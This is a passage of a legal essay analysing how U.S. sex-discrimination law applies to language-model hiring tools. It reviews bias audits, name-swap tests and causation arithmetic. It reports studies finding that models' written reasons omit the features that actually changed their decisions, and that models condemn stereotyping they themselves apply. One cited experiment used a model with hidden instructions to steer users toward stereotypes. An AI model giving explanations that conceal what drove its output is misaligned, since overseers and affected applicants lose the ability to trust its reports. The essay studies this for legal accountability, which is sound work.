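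With a bare prompt, the warnings kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates then appeared, even with the warnings still in the prompt. The gaps favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, and were generally smaller for sex than for race. They persisted after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's page.

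Karvonen and Marks also read the models' stated reasons and found none that mentioned race or sex. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates and for women. The researchers read its reasons for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's identity, and again found no mention of race or sex.

One of those résumés described a long career in military and government IT. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model produced a recommendation to interview her, on the grounds that her skills were transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, it produced a recommendation to reject him, with the same background listed as a weakness. The names differ in both race and sex, so this pair can't show which one mattered. Hopkins could point to a comment about charm school as evidence of stereotyping, while Baker would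 have only a plausible paragraph about his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

### An assertive job posting

Swapping only the candidate's name tests whether a model treats women worse than men for a given job. Such tests usually leave out a central fact of Hopkins's case, that her work called for qualities people associate with men. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, came closer to her situation by varying the job posting as well as the candidate's sex.

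Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, prepared 40 fictitious job postings. Half used assertive language, which psychologists call "agentic." One, for a Senior Sales Strategist, sought an ambitious and decisive person who thrives on competition. The other half used "communal" language about cooperation and support, with titles such as Patient Care Coordinator. The researchers then prompted six small open-weight models, from Meta, Mistral, Google, Alibaba, Microsoft and DeepSeek, to act as a recruitment agent and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The prompt gave the candidate's sex and said he or she was looking for work, but included no résumé.

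Each average below comes from 120 ratings, one by each model for each of 20 postings.

| Candidate | Assertive posting | Communal posting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Man | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.) The drop for women was very unlikely to be due to chance, while the drop for men was not statistically significant. Three of the models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi 3, showed a significant drop for women when analysed separately.

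The two kinds of posting had different titles as well as different wording, so the researchers tested each part alone. With only the descriptions, women's scores still fell by 0.69 points under assertive language, while men's fell by 0.28, which was not statistically significant. With only the titles, neither change was significant. The effect on women also disappeared when the models played a job seeker and rated their own interest in the job.

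This experiment resembles Hopkins's case because the disadvantage depends on the kind of work. Brennan's catch-22 begins with a job that requires aggressiveness and an assumption that women lack it. An auditor who ignored the wording of the postings and pooled the results would report a slight preference for women, who scored about 7.13 on average, compared with 6.98 for men.

But *Bostock* calls for comparing a man and a woman considered for the same job, and those results are less helpful to women. A woman scored only 0.13 points below a man for an assertive posting, while a man scored 0.42 points below a woman for a communal one. A man applying for a job coordinating patient care therefore has the clearer complaint.

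Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the result as a penalty for women when a posting uses assertive language. They had no neutrally worded posting for comparison, so it could equally be a bonus for women when a posting uses communal language. They also tested the change for women and the change for men separately, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the two changes differ.

The models also did not penalize anyone for being forceful, because the experiments gave the candidates no personalities. The models had only each candidate's sex as information, so they could only make assumptions about them, as Isabell Slack's supervisor did. Testing for the kind of penalty Hopkins faced would require attributing the same forceful cover letter to a man and to a woman, and none of these experiments did so.

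The experiment also has more ordinary limits. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models may behave differently. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that telling the model almost nothing about the candidate except their sex probably exaggerates the effect. The experiment also tested suggesting jobs to people, as job boards do, rather than screening applicants.

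### What a preference for women means for the doctrine

Men can bring the same claims as women. If a model scores Andrew lower than it would have scored him as Anna, and he misses an interview as a result, his complaint is as good as a woman's would be in the same position. The employer cannot answer it by saying that women have historically had a harder time. Nor can an employer defeat a woman's complaint by showing that its model prefers women on average, because the model can still mark one woman down for a particular job.

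It is less clear that these models are stereotyping men. A gap in scores shows that sex mattered, but not why. The VoxDev article suggests that the training text may overrepresent certain social views, or that developers may have overcompensated when they trained their models to avoid bias. If a model favours women because its training text describes them as more conscientious, it is applying a descriptive stereotype, though a flattering one. If it favours them because its developers overcompensated, the score may not reflect any assumption about women's traits. Andrew could still rely on the change-one-thing test from *Bostock*, but Brennan's passage about assuming and insisting would not help him much.

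Flattering stereotypes can also harm the people they flatter. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate women more favourably than men for warmth and morality, but associate competence and dominance with men. This is called the "women-are-wonderful" effect. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) tested four models for it, with about 45,000 comparisons for each. Changing the sex of a person in a story changed 5.2 to 19.1 percent of the models' verdicts about blame, mostly in women's favour.

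The psychological research that study cites found that people's favourable view of women is conditional: they reward women for caring roles and penalize them for departing from those roles. That fairly describes what happened to Hopkins. The study's own experiment concerned blame rather than jobs, so it doesn't show that a model would penalize a forceful woman. But it suggests why an average preference for women should not reassure an employer very much.

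### The newest models

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent test of commercial models. It used 572 real CVs and 11 job descriptions to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, along with two "decision models," JEV and Laya, which return a choice or a probability without writing text. Each model judged how well a CV fitted the job on seven criteria, and the researchers combined those judgments into a score out of 100. They signalled sex by adding one line to the CV, either a name or a statement such as "Gender: Female."

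Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant difference between men and women, though the estimates all slightly favoured women, by 0.02 to 0.33 points. JEV favoured women by 0.12 to 0.16 points. Laya favoured men by 0.08 points when the signal was a name and showed no difference when the CV stated the person's sex. The JEV and Laya gaps were statistically significant but tiny.

The GPT models' scores were unstable. The researchers ran the unchanged CVs through each model seven times and compared the shortlists of five candidates. On average, nearly 30 percent of GPT-6 Luna's usual shortlist dropped out on each run, compared with 18 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 3 percent of JEV's. Adding a line about sex changed the GPT shortlists about as much as rerunning the same CVs did, or less, so a small bias could go undetected. With scores this unstable, rerunning a woman's CV once under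 a man's name proves little, because her score might have changed just as much under her own.

In September 2026, Guey, Bougault and colleagues tested models from a wider range of companies for *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026). They rebuilt ten published or forthcoming bias tests and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. In the hiring test, each model had to choose between two equally good candidates. GPT-5.2 and five others clearly favoured women, while DeepSeek V3.2, MiMo V2.5 and Mistral Large showed almost no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, on the ground that it could not choose from names alone.

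In another of the tests, the models made yes-or-no decisions about one person at a time and showed almost no net difference between the sexes. But when they wrote freely about people, their descriptions tended to follow stereotypes. Guey and colleagues compared the tests' rankings of the models from most to least biased and found that they agreed no more than chance would produce. A vendor therefore can't claim, on the basis of a good result on one of these tests, that its model is less biased than a competitor's.

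These two studies cover fairly recent systems, but the published tests of hiring decisions by Anthropic's and Google's models seem to stop at earlier releases, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### From a test to a hiring tool

The experiments support a modest version of the factual premise in Bornstein's argument. In many models, changing only the signal of a person's sex has changed the average output, usually by a small amount and more often in women's favour than in men's. The experiments don't show that language models generally rate women lower than men, and they provide very little evidence about whether models penalize people for defying a stereotype.

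These tests also don't establish what happens to applicants at any particular company, because none of the researchers tested a vendor's finished hiring product on its real applicants. Such a product may remove names, use its own instructions and cutoffs, or combine a language model with other software, so a plaintiff can't assume that a bad result in a simple test will carry over to it. An employer can't assume that a clean result will carry over either, since Karvonen and Marks found that a paragraph about company culture could produce a gap that was absent without it. Ul Haq and colleagues warn that their results do not certify any model as fair for hiring, and recommend testing each system on its employer's real applicant data.

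A name swap also leaves other proxies for sex in a real application unchanged. Karvonen and Marks tested such proxies for race by removing the names and adding membership of an alumni group. The group was either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. Several open-weight models favoured the candidates from the Black institutions. A comparable test for sex might use a women's college, and a model that passed a name-swap test could still fail it.

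Finally, a person often makes the decision after reading a model's recommendation, but may not correct the model's biases. In a later University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for a job. Without advice, their choices showed little racial bias. When a simulated AI gave them racially biased recommendations, their choices took on the same bias. All the candidates were men, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow recommendations biased by sex as readily.

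## Proving that sex changed a model's decision

A woman who sues over an employer's model has to show that her sex affected what happened to her. In *Price Waterhouse*, four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court said that sex played a motivating part in a decision if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment it decided, would have named her sex as one of them in a truthful answer.

Brennan preferred this test to the but-for test, which he called "a hypothetical construct." He thought the statute pointed courts to the actual moment of decision. That makes sense for people, who have reasons, know some of them and sometimes record them. For a language model, the hypothetical question is easier to answer. Nobody can inspect the model as it produces a score and read off a reason, but anyone with access to it can run the same file under a man's name and see what score it gives.

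### Asking for the reasons

A manager who saw only a score can truthfully cite it as the reason for a decision, so a court might turn to the model's own explanation. An employer can have the model write a paragraph of reasons beside each score. This paragraph resembles a partner's comment on Hopkins, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may give the reasons that usually appear in a hiring memo rather than the ones that affected the score.

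Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models for influences missing from their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. For each feature that might matter, such as sex or fluency in Spanish, the researchers had software write two versions of a file, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. They then looked for features that changed decisions but that the model cited as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

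In the hiring test, which used 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description, sex was one of these features for five of the seven models, raising women's interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the ground that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, so an applicant who saw only the rejection would have seen an ordinary concern about debt.

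Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics much more openly. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In the loan test, it often noted a demographic trait and then called it irrelevant. A remark like that in the records would give a plaintiff evidence similar to the partner's reference to "a lady candidate," which O'Connor thought proved only that he had noticed Hopkins's sex.

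The study provides stronger evidence that stated reasons are incomplete than it does about the size of any bias. About a third of the effects it detected had confidence intervals that included zero, and its hiring test used only one job, in software engineering. Arcuschin and colleagues also caution that detecting an effect with their method is a reason for further auditing, not a finding of discrimination.

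A lawyer would prove very little by instead asking the model whether it is fair to judge people by their sex, because it would almost certainly answer no even if it had done so itself. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. With no other information, the models typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at about 70 percent. In a second experiment, the models solved a similar puzzle about a pilot and a flight attendant, then rated a person who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who did. Human participants typically rated this person 3 or 4 out of 7, while GPT-4o typically gave a 2 and Claude gave a 1 for fairness every time.

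Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, which seems a little unfair. In the hospital puzzle, the models almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that is right, a man and a woman who have performed surgery are equally certain to be doctors, and the person in the second experiment had made a mistake. Still, the models used sex to guess who had which job, then severely criticized someone who appeared to do the same. A model's written disapproval of stereotyping is therefore poor evidence that its scores are free of stereotypes.

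The model's explanations should not help the employer much either. Brennan wrote that an employer cannot win a mixed-motive case with a legitimate reason "if that reason did not motivate it at the time of the decision." A model's statement that an applicant lacks experience shows that a legitimate reason was available, but not that this reason affected the score.

### Running the file again

The name-swap test substitutes for a truthful answer. Its legal basis is the instruction in *Bostock* to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. The U.S. Supreme Court also described an employer who intentionally relies on an employee's sex, then restated the idea by saying that a violation occurs "if changing the employee's sex would have yielded a different choice by the employer." Plaintiffs will therefore argue that if swapping the name changes the decision, that proves reliance on sex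 without proof of anyone's state of mind. Employers will answer that Justice Gorsuch was writing about people who knew what they were doing, and that a swap proves only causation. That is a fair answer on intent, but plaintiffs must prove causation before intent is considered.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. Sendhil Mullainathan, a coauthor, had helped run the 2004 experiment with made-up résumés. That experiment could not show that a particular employer had rejected a particular applicant because of race. Courts often require that kind of proof. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court rejected a Black prisoner's challenge to his death sentence because his statistics on race and capital punishment in Georgia did not prove discrimination in his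 own case.

It is hard to prove that sex changed a manager's decision about one candidate. She may lie about why she rejected someone, or may not know. Her other decisions may not help either, because a firm that has hired ten people in five years using twenty qualifications has probably never considered two matching candidates. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one feature of a candidate and see whether the decision changes. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, so they propose running it.

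"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" distinguishes the "screener," which scores each applicant, from the "trainer," which builds the screener from past data, and proposes examining both. If a company trained a program to find the salespeople who will bring in the most revenue, a court could ask whether revenue was a sensible thing to predict and whose records the company used. Examining the trainer is harder when an employer rents a language model, because a laboratory trained the model to predict text and give answers that people like, with no particular job in mind, and the employer never had the training data. A lawyer can still rerun the screener, so most of the evidence has to come from the name-swap test, which changes the name on an application from a man's to a woman's and compares the results.

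Kleinberg and colleagues also attach conditions to their optimism. They think the law should require companies to store the algorithm and its data and open them to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

### How the other side would attack the test

An employer's expert will point out that a name also suggests ethnicity, class and age, so a model that prefers Andrew to Anna may be responding to something other than sex. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts to compare different signals of membership in the same group. The signals' effects only partly overlapped, and the choice of signal could change both the size and direction of the measured bias.

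It is best to test several signals of sex, because a name can also suggest class. Arcuschin and colleagues' software changed pronouns in some tests, changed "Neil" to "Neila" in others, and sometimes added a phrase such as "male Director." If a woman's score rises when her name is replaced with various men's names that suggest a similar age and background, and also when only the pronouns change, class is an unlikely explanation.

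The expert can also challenge the prompt. The same paper on pain management describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Whether they asked for a rating or a ranking affected the results about as much as the demographic signals did. A plaintiff therefore needs the prompt the employer used. It isn't enough for the employer to show that its prompt told the model to ignore sex, because *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* found that all five models it tested still favored women when given that instruction.

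Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, show that the choice of test can change which model looks least biased. In one experiment, they used seven models to write questions designed to provoke offensive answers about women, and put the questions to four chatbots. Llama 3 8B seemed the most prone to offensive answers across all the questions, but a tester who used only those written by Mistral 7B would have concluded that it was the least biased of the four. Zollo and colleagues use the term "d-hacking," short for discrimination hacking, for deploying a system that looks fair on a superficial test but discriminates in practice, which a developer may do unintentionally.

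In another experiment, which bears more directly on hiring, they generated 250 résumés for a social work job and gave each one white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names in turn. Small language models summarized the résumés, and another model played a hiring manager who read the summaries. The summaries were about equally good for every group on a standard quality measure, which checks how closely a summary's wording matches a reference version. But when Llama 2 7B wrote the summaries, the simulated manager chose white candidates for interviews at a rate about 5 percent higher than the rate for Black or Hispanic candidates. The gap shrank considerably when the summarizing model never saw the names, so most of the bias probably came from the summaries.

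Zollo and colleagues offer this experiment as an illustration rather than a realistic simulation, and it concerned race. But it shows that an investigator should test whether swapping a name changes the final decision. An employer that tested only the quality of its summaries would have found nothing wrong. Software that interviews applicants should likewise be tested over full conversations, because in another experiment one model looked less biased than another in single exchanges but more biased in longer conversations.

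The practical objections may be harder to overcome than the scientific ones. Vendors replace their models, and Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias reversed between model generations, so a test of this year's model is weak evidence about last year's rejection. Applicants also can't run an employer's system themselves, and a plaintiff usually gets access only in discovery, after she has persuaded a judge that her complaint is plausible. By then the employer may no longer have the version that scored her.

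### A gap of eight points

Suppose a plaintiff gets access to the employer's model. (The figures in this example are invented.) Her expert runs each of 100 applications through the model twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The model advances 62 percent of the applications under men's names and 54 percent under women's names.

Dividing 54 by 62 gives 0.87, which satisfies the federal four-fifths rule of thumb. But that rule is a rough screen for disparate impact, and passing it does not defeat a claim of disparate treatment.

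The model rejected 46 files under women's names and 38 under men's. The extra 8 rejections are about 17 percent of the women's 46. It is tempting to conclude that a rejected woman had a 17 percent chance of advancing if she had been a man. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show why this is wrong. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both the cause and the outcome occurred. This is close to what lawyers mean by but-for causation. In an experiment like this one, its minimum is

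(rejection rate as women − rejection rate as men) ÷ rejection rate as women = (46 − 38) ÷ 46 ≈ 17 percent.

The true figure equals the minimum only if being a woman never helps an applicant. If it helps some and hurts others, the two effects partly cancel in the totals, and sex has caused more of the women's rejections than the totals suggest. Three very different models could produce the same totals:

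| Result for 100 files | Being a woman never helps | It sometimes helps | It helps as often as the totals allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances under both names | 54 | 34 | 16 |
| Advances only as a man | 8 | 28 | 46 |
| Advances only as a woman | 0 | 20 | 38 |
| Rejected under both names | 38 | 18 | 0 |
| Share of the women's rejections caused by sex | 17% | 61% | 100% |

The assumption that being a woman never helps is probably false for language models. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, even the model that favoured men overall sometimes accepted only the woman in a pair. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models and found that changing the name could change how a summary framed identical qualifications, but that these changes did not consistently favour any group.

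A plaintiff usually has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, so for but-for causation she must show a probability above 50 percent that her sex changed the decision. Courts in other fields have often asked whether exposure more than doubled the risk of harm, because the minimum probability of causation is then above 50 percent. Here the risk of rejection rises by a factor of 1.21. Tian and Pearl call the doubling rule conservative because the true probability can be higher than the minimum, but a plaintiff who has only these totals can't show that it is higher. The 17 percent is also an average over all the rejected files, and her own chance may have been much higher or lower.

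She may do better under the motivating-factor test, which has been enough for liability since the 1991 amendments. If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, an eight-point gap is good evidence that the model responds to sex. The employer can still argue that sex played no part in *her* rejection, and in the first column that could be true of 38 of the 46. If the model produces numerical scores, they may resolve this dispute. If her score rises under a man's name, her sex arguably played a part, even if the higher score would still have missed the cutoff.

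Her expert can also run the same file through the model under both names and compare the decisions. This is impossible with people. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so researchers can't observe both outcomes for the same patient and have to work from totals. If the expert kept the paired results, he can count how many files advanced only under the man's name and find out which column describes the model. He should also rerun the files unchanged, since some decisions will flip by chance.

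### Replaying her own file

The most useful file to test is the plaintiff's own. To rerun it, the expert needs the version of the model that scored her, the full prompt, including the employer's instructions, and the settings that control randomness. If the model ranked her against other applicants, he needs their files too. He first runs her file unchanged to check that he can reproduce the rejection. Then he changes only the details that signal her sex.

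If the settings leave no randomness, a single run under each name may be enough. Otherwise he has to repeat the test many times. Suppose her file advances in 60 of 200 runs under her own name and in 150 of 200 under men's names. Her risk of rejection is 70 percent as a woman and 25 percent as a man. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the probability that she would have advanced as a man is at least (70 − 25) ÷ 70, or 64 percent. She has probably shown but-for causation, which she could not do with the audit of 100 files.

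Another woman rejected by the same model might have a weaker file that advances in 10 of 200 runs under her own name and 12 of 200 under men's names. The minimum probability that her sex changed the decision is then about 1 percent, and a difference of two runs could easily be chance. Replay would help the employer in her case. The results under men's names are the kind of objective evidence Brennan expected from employers, and they are more reliable than a manager's recollection two years later.

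A replay reproduces only the model's part of the decision. If a manager made the final choice, the plaintiff also has to show that the manager relied on the score. Records of how often the manager departed from the model's recommendations would help show this.

### Equal averages

In the second example, also invented, a model scores applications out of 10 and penalizes people who depart from the stereotype of their sex. Equal numbers of men and women apply, all with the same qualifications. Half of each group write assertively, and the other half write in a more accommodating style.

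| | Assertive | Accommodating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 7.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Women | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Average | 7.4 | 7.4 | |

Every assertive woman and every accommodating man scores 0.8 points lower than an otherwise identical person of the other sex, but an auditor who compares men with women, or assertive applicants with accommodating ones, finds no difference. Even a name-swap test finds nothing if the auditor reports only the average change, because changing a man's name to a woman's lowers an assertive applicant's score by 0.8 points and raises an accommodating applicant's by the same amount.

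To detect stereotyping, an investigator has to vary sex and manner together. She writes an assertive and an accommodating version of each application, runs both under men's and women's names, and compares all four results. A woman's name lowers the score by 0.8 for assertive applicants and raises it by 0.8 for accommodating ones. The 1.6 difference between these effects, which statisticians call an interaction, is the evidence of stereotyping. The two versions are hard to write because the assertive one easily ends up claiming more achievements, so the investigator should have people check that both describe the same qualifications.

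An auditor who didn't think of assertiveness could still notice a problem by looking at the individual changes as well as their average. In this example, every score rises or falls by 0.8 when the name changes, which should prompt the auditor to ask what the files that rose have in common. *Bias in the Tails* recommends looking beyond group averages for a similar reason.

If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 7.5, the assertive men and accommodating women get interviews, and the other half of each sex does not. Men and women pass at the same rate, so the rejected applicants would probably have to claim disparate treatment. An assertive woman can point to an assertive man who got an interview, as *Bostock* suggests, or to a more conventionally feminine woman, as Herz's broad reading would allow. An accommodating man can make the same comparisons in reverse. These two applicants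 are in the same position as Hannah and Bob in Gorsuch's opinion, and the employer is liable to both if they can also prove intent. If the cutoff were 6.5, the model would be just as biased, but nobody would lose an interview because of it, since every applicant would get one.

The employer may argue that the assertive woman really was abrasive. Price Waterhouse made a similar argument about Hopkins, and Brennan replied that the Court had to decide whether the partners had reacted badly to her personality because she was a woman, not "whether Ms. Hopkins is nice." The four-way test addresses the same question for a model by giving a man the same personality.

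## When stereotyped text alone is unlawful

When a model writes prose instead of scoring people, it can be harder to say how a stereotype has harmed anyone. A manager may have a model draft a reference letter or performance review that someone else uses to make a decision. An employee may ask the company's chatbot how big a raise to request. Or a model may write about women and men in general, rather than any real person, in a training exercise or a children's story.

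Title VII's main provision on employers covers some stereotyped text, but not, for example, a story about a helpless princess. The plaintiff must be an employee or applicant and must show that the employer treated her worse because of her sex in her "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment." A review that costs a woman her bonus fits that description if she can prove that her sex changed the review.

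Under a separate provision, an employer may not publish a job advertisement that indicates a preference for one sex, unless the job genuinely requires someone of that sex. An employer whose model writes an advertisement for "a confident young salesman who knows how to close" probably breaks that rule by publishing it. The assertive job postings in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment probably don't break it, because asking for someone ambitious and decisive doesn't on its face indicate a preference for men.

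### How little harm is enough

Until recently, many courts would have dismissed most complaints about text because the harm was too small. The U.S. Supreme Court lowered the threshold for harm in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). Jatonya Muldrow was a police sergeant in an intelligence unit, where the outgoing commander called her a "workhorse." The new commander, who sometimes called her "Mrs." instead of "Sergeant," had her transferred and replaced her with a man. The commander testified that the man seemed a better fit for the unit's "very dangerous" work.

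Muldrow kept her rank and pay but lost her FBI credentials, a take-home car and a regular weekday schedule. She went from major investigations to supervising neighbourhood patrols. The lower courts ruled against her because they did not consider these losses significant. All nine justices voted to set that ruling aside. Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that an employee challenging a transfer must show "some harm respecting an identifiable term or condition of employment," but that the harm need not be significant. The statute forbids treating someone worse because of sex but does not specify "how much worse."

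Justice Kavanaugh would have gone further and required a plaintiff to show only that the employer's action changed a term, condition or privilege of her job, because the "discrimination is harm." He expected the majority's test to make little practical difference, since almost anyone transferred because of sex could point to some loss of time, satisfaction, prestige, career prospects or networking opportunities. Justice Alito wrote that he had "no idea" what the new test meant. He observed that people do not say they were harmed when the supermarket runs out of their favourite peanut butter. He predicted that lower courts would choose their words more carefully but otherwise carry on as before.

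Kavanaugh's list seems to help a woman who received a stereotyped review, because the review could easily damage her prestige or prospects. But Kagan also wrote that each kind of discrimination in the provision "occurs by way of an employment action," and a paragraph in a personnel file may not be one. Sperino (2025) criticizes the Court for leaving this open. The opinion does not settle whether a negative evaluation given because of a protected trait is enough by itself, or even whether an employer can give women pink pens and men blue ones, an example the justices and lawyers discussed at oral argument. Sperino expects courts to struggle with such questions for decades.

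### Reviews and reference letters

A lawyer for employers told Bloomberg Government that many employees now argue that a performance improvement plan, a formal list of faults to correct by a deadline, is "some harm" in itself (*Justices’ New Bias Test Puts Performance Reviews in Legal Bind*).

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, rejected one such claim in *Walsh v. HNTB Corporation* (2026). Joanne Walsh, an IT worker in her fifties, sued for age discrimination after her employer put her on a three-month plan that described her as "contentious" and reluctant to engage with colleagues. During the plan, her team leader told her the company could replace her with "younger, cheaper people." She completed the plan and resigned about ten months later.

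The First Circuit applied *Muldrow* because the age discrimination statute uses the same words about terms and conditions as Title VII. It reasoned that a performance improvement plan is not an adverse action if it merely warns an employee or helps her improve. According to Parker Poe's summary of the ruling, *Placing Employee on PIP Insufficient Basis for Discrimination* (2026), Walsh's plan had not changed her duties, title, pay or ability to pursue other opportunities at the company.

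Suppose a manager gives a model the same notes on two salespeople, Elena and Mark, and the model writes reviews that praise Mark's results and Elena's warmth with clients. If nobody uses the reviews, Elena has a weaker claim than Walsh, whose plan at least threatened her. If a committee reads them and gives Mark the larger bonus, Elena has lost compensation. The bonus is the employment action, and the review is evidence, like the partners' comments on Hopkins. In an intermediate case, the review might make Elena ineligible for a transfer she hasn't yet requested. After *Muldrow*, that should probably be enough harm, because the review has already closed off an opportunity.

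Reference letters raise an extra difficulty because employers often write them for people who have left. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), a case about a bad reference, the Supreme Court held that Title VII's ban on retaliation protects former employees. A woman whose former employer sent a lukewarm letter because of her sex would argue that the ban on discrimination protects her too.

Some evidence suggests that models write such letters. In 2023, Wan and colleagues changed only the sex of the person in a biography and found that the models' recommendation letters presented men as more assertive and accomplished and women as warmer. An employer may answer that a manager edits the draft before signing it. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues tested whether a stereotype survives that kind of human involvement.

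In one experiment, 123 university students wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate based on a short biography. Some students received a biography of a man, and others received the same biography with a woman's name and pronouns. One group wrote without AI. Another could consult a version of Llama 3.3 instructed to consider only the graduate's experience and skills. The remaining students used the same model, which had hidden instructions to steer men and women towards stereotyped careers. A program then classified each sentence as "agentic" (about achievement and independence) or "communal" (about warmth and cooperation). The gap is the share of agentic sentences in plans for men minus the share in plans for women.

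| Assistance | Gap when the model wrote alone | Gap when students wrote |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.117 |
| Neutral instructions | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| Biased instructions | 0.343 | 0.242 |

The students wrote the final text themselves but kept much of the model's bias. Nearly all of that bias came from playing down women's achievements, while the descriptions of men hardly changed. Students who used the biased model also recommended an occupation dominated by the graduate's own sex in 71 percent of their essays, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

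This should worry an employer who relies on human editing. But the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary model would mislead a manager, because Hossain and colleagues had instructed theirs to stereotype. Their neutral model had special instructions too. Students who worked without AI also produced a gap, which was barely statistically significant. Those who used the neutral model produced a smaller gap that could be due to chance. A carefully instructed model might therefore help an employer avoid stereotyped reviews.

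### Advice from the company's chatbot

When a chatbot writes to the employee herself, the harm depends on whether she follows its advice. Suppose Elena asks her employer's chatbot what raise to request. It suggests 4 percent, though it would have suggested 6 percent to a man with her record. She asks for 4 percent and gets it. Her pay is lower than it would have been, which is far more harm than *Muldrow* requires. If she ignores the advice, asks for 6 percent and gets it, she has lost nothing.

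The employer will say that it gave Elena what she asked for. She can reply that the employer also supplied the figure, but this works only if the employer is responsible for what its chatbot writes. Apparently no court has decided such a case. These disputes may be less likely if the chatbot has access to the company's pay records, since Salinas and colleagues found that giving a model a relevant number usually removed the gap in its salary advice.

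Often only the manner of a message changes with the recipient's sex. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to write persuasive messages on 150 subjects, once for a male recipient and once for a female one. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each pair on 19 features of style. Every model wrote differently to men and women. Messages to women were generally more affectionate, polite and emotional, while those to men were more direct and focused on practical goals. For example, one model invited a brother to learn a language by writing that it could be a "game-changer" for their careers, but emphasized spending quality time together when it invited a sister.

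The pattern held across five model families, though the prompts explicitly stated the recipient's sex, and having one model judge another's tone is an imperfect measure. A workplace chatbot that writes this way is stereotyping its readers. But when Elena receives a friendlier memo than Mark, it is hard to identify a term of employment that is worse as a result, unless his memo also contains information about promotions that hers omits.

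An employee who has lost no pay or opportunity can still sue over a hostile work environment. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Harassment?* (2026) explains that the mistreatment must be because of sex or another protected trait, the employee must experience it as abusive, and a reasonable person must agree. The mistreatment must also be "severe or pervasive." One assault may be severe enough, and daily insults pervasive enough, but courts regularly dismiss claims over teasing, offhand comments and isolated incidents. They consider how often the conduct occurred, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with the employee's work.

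One case the Congressional Research Service describes resembles Beyer's advice to Hopkins. An employer told a gay man to act more masculine by removing his piercings and changing his hair, and to take down a social media status showing that he was dating a man. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that he was mistreated because of his sexual orientation but found no hostile environment because the incidents were isolated. If the firm had made Hopkins a partner, Beyer's advice probably wouldn't have created a hostile environment either. A chatbot telling a woman once to smile more clearly wouldn't create one.

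Courts disagree about whether *Muldrow* lowered this standard as well. In *Russell v. Driscoll* (2025), a man at an Army hospital in Kansas complained about a supervisor who held separate meetings for men and women and assigned them different books to read. An internal investigation found that she had discriminated by sex, but he lost because her conduct was not severe or pervasive. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that a transfer changes the conditions of employment by itself, whereas a series of slights does so only when it becomes bad enough. The court thought that without this requirement, a hostile environment would be no different from the individual acts that make it up.

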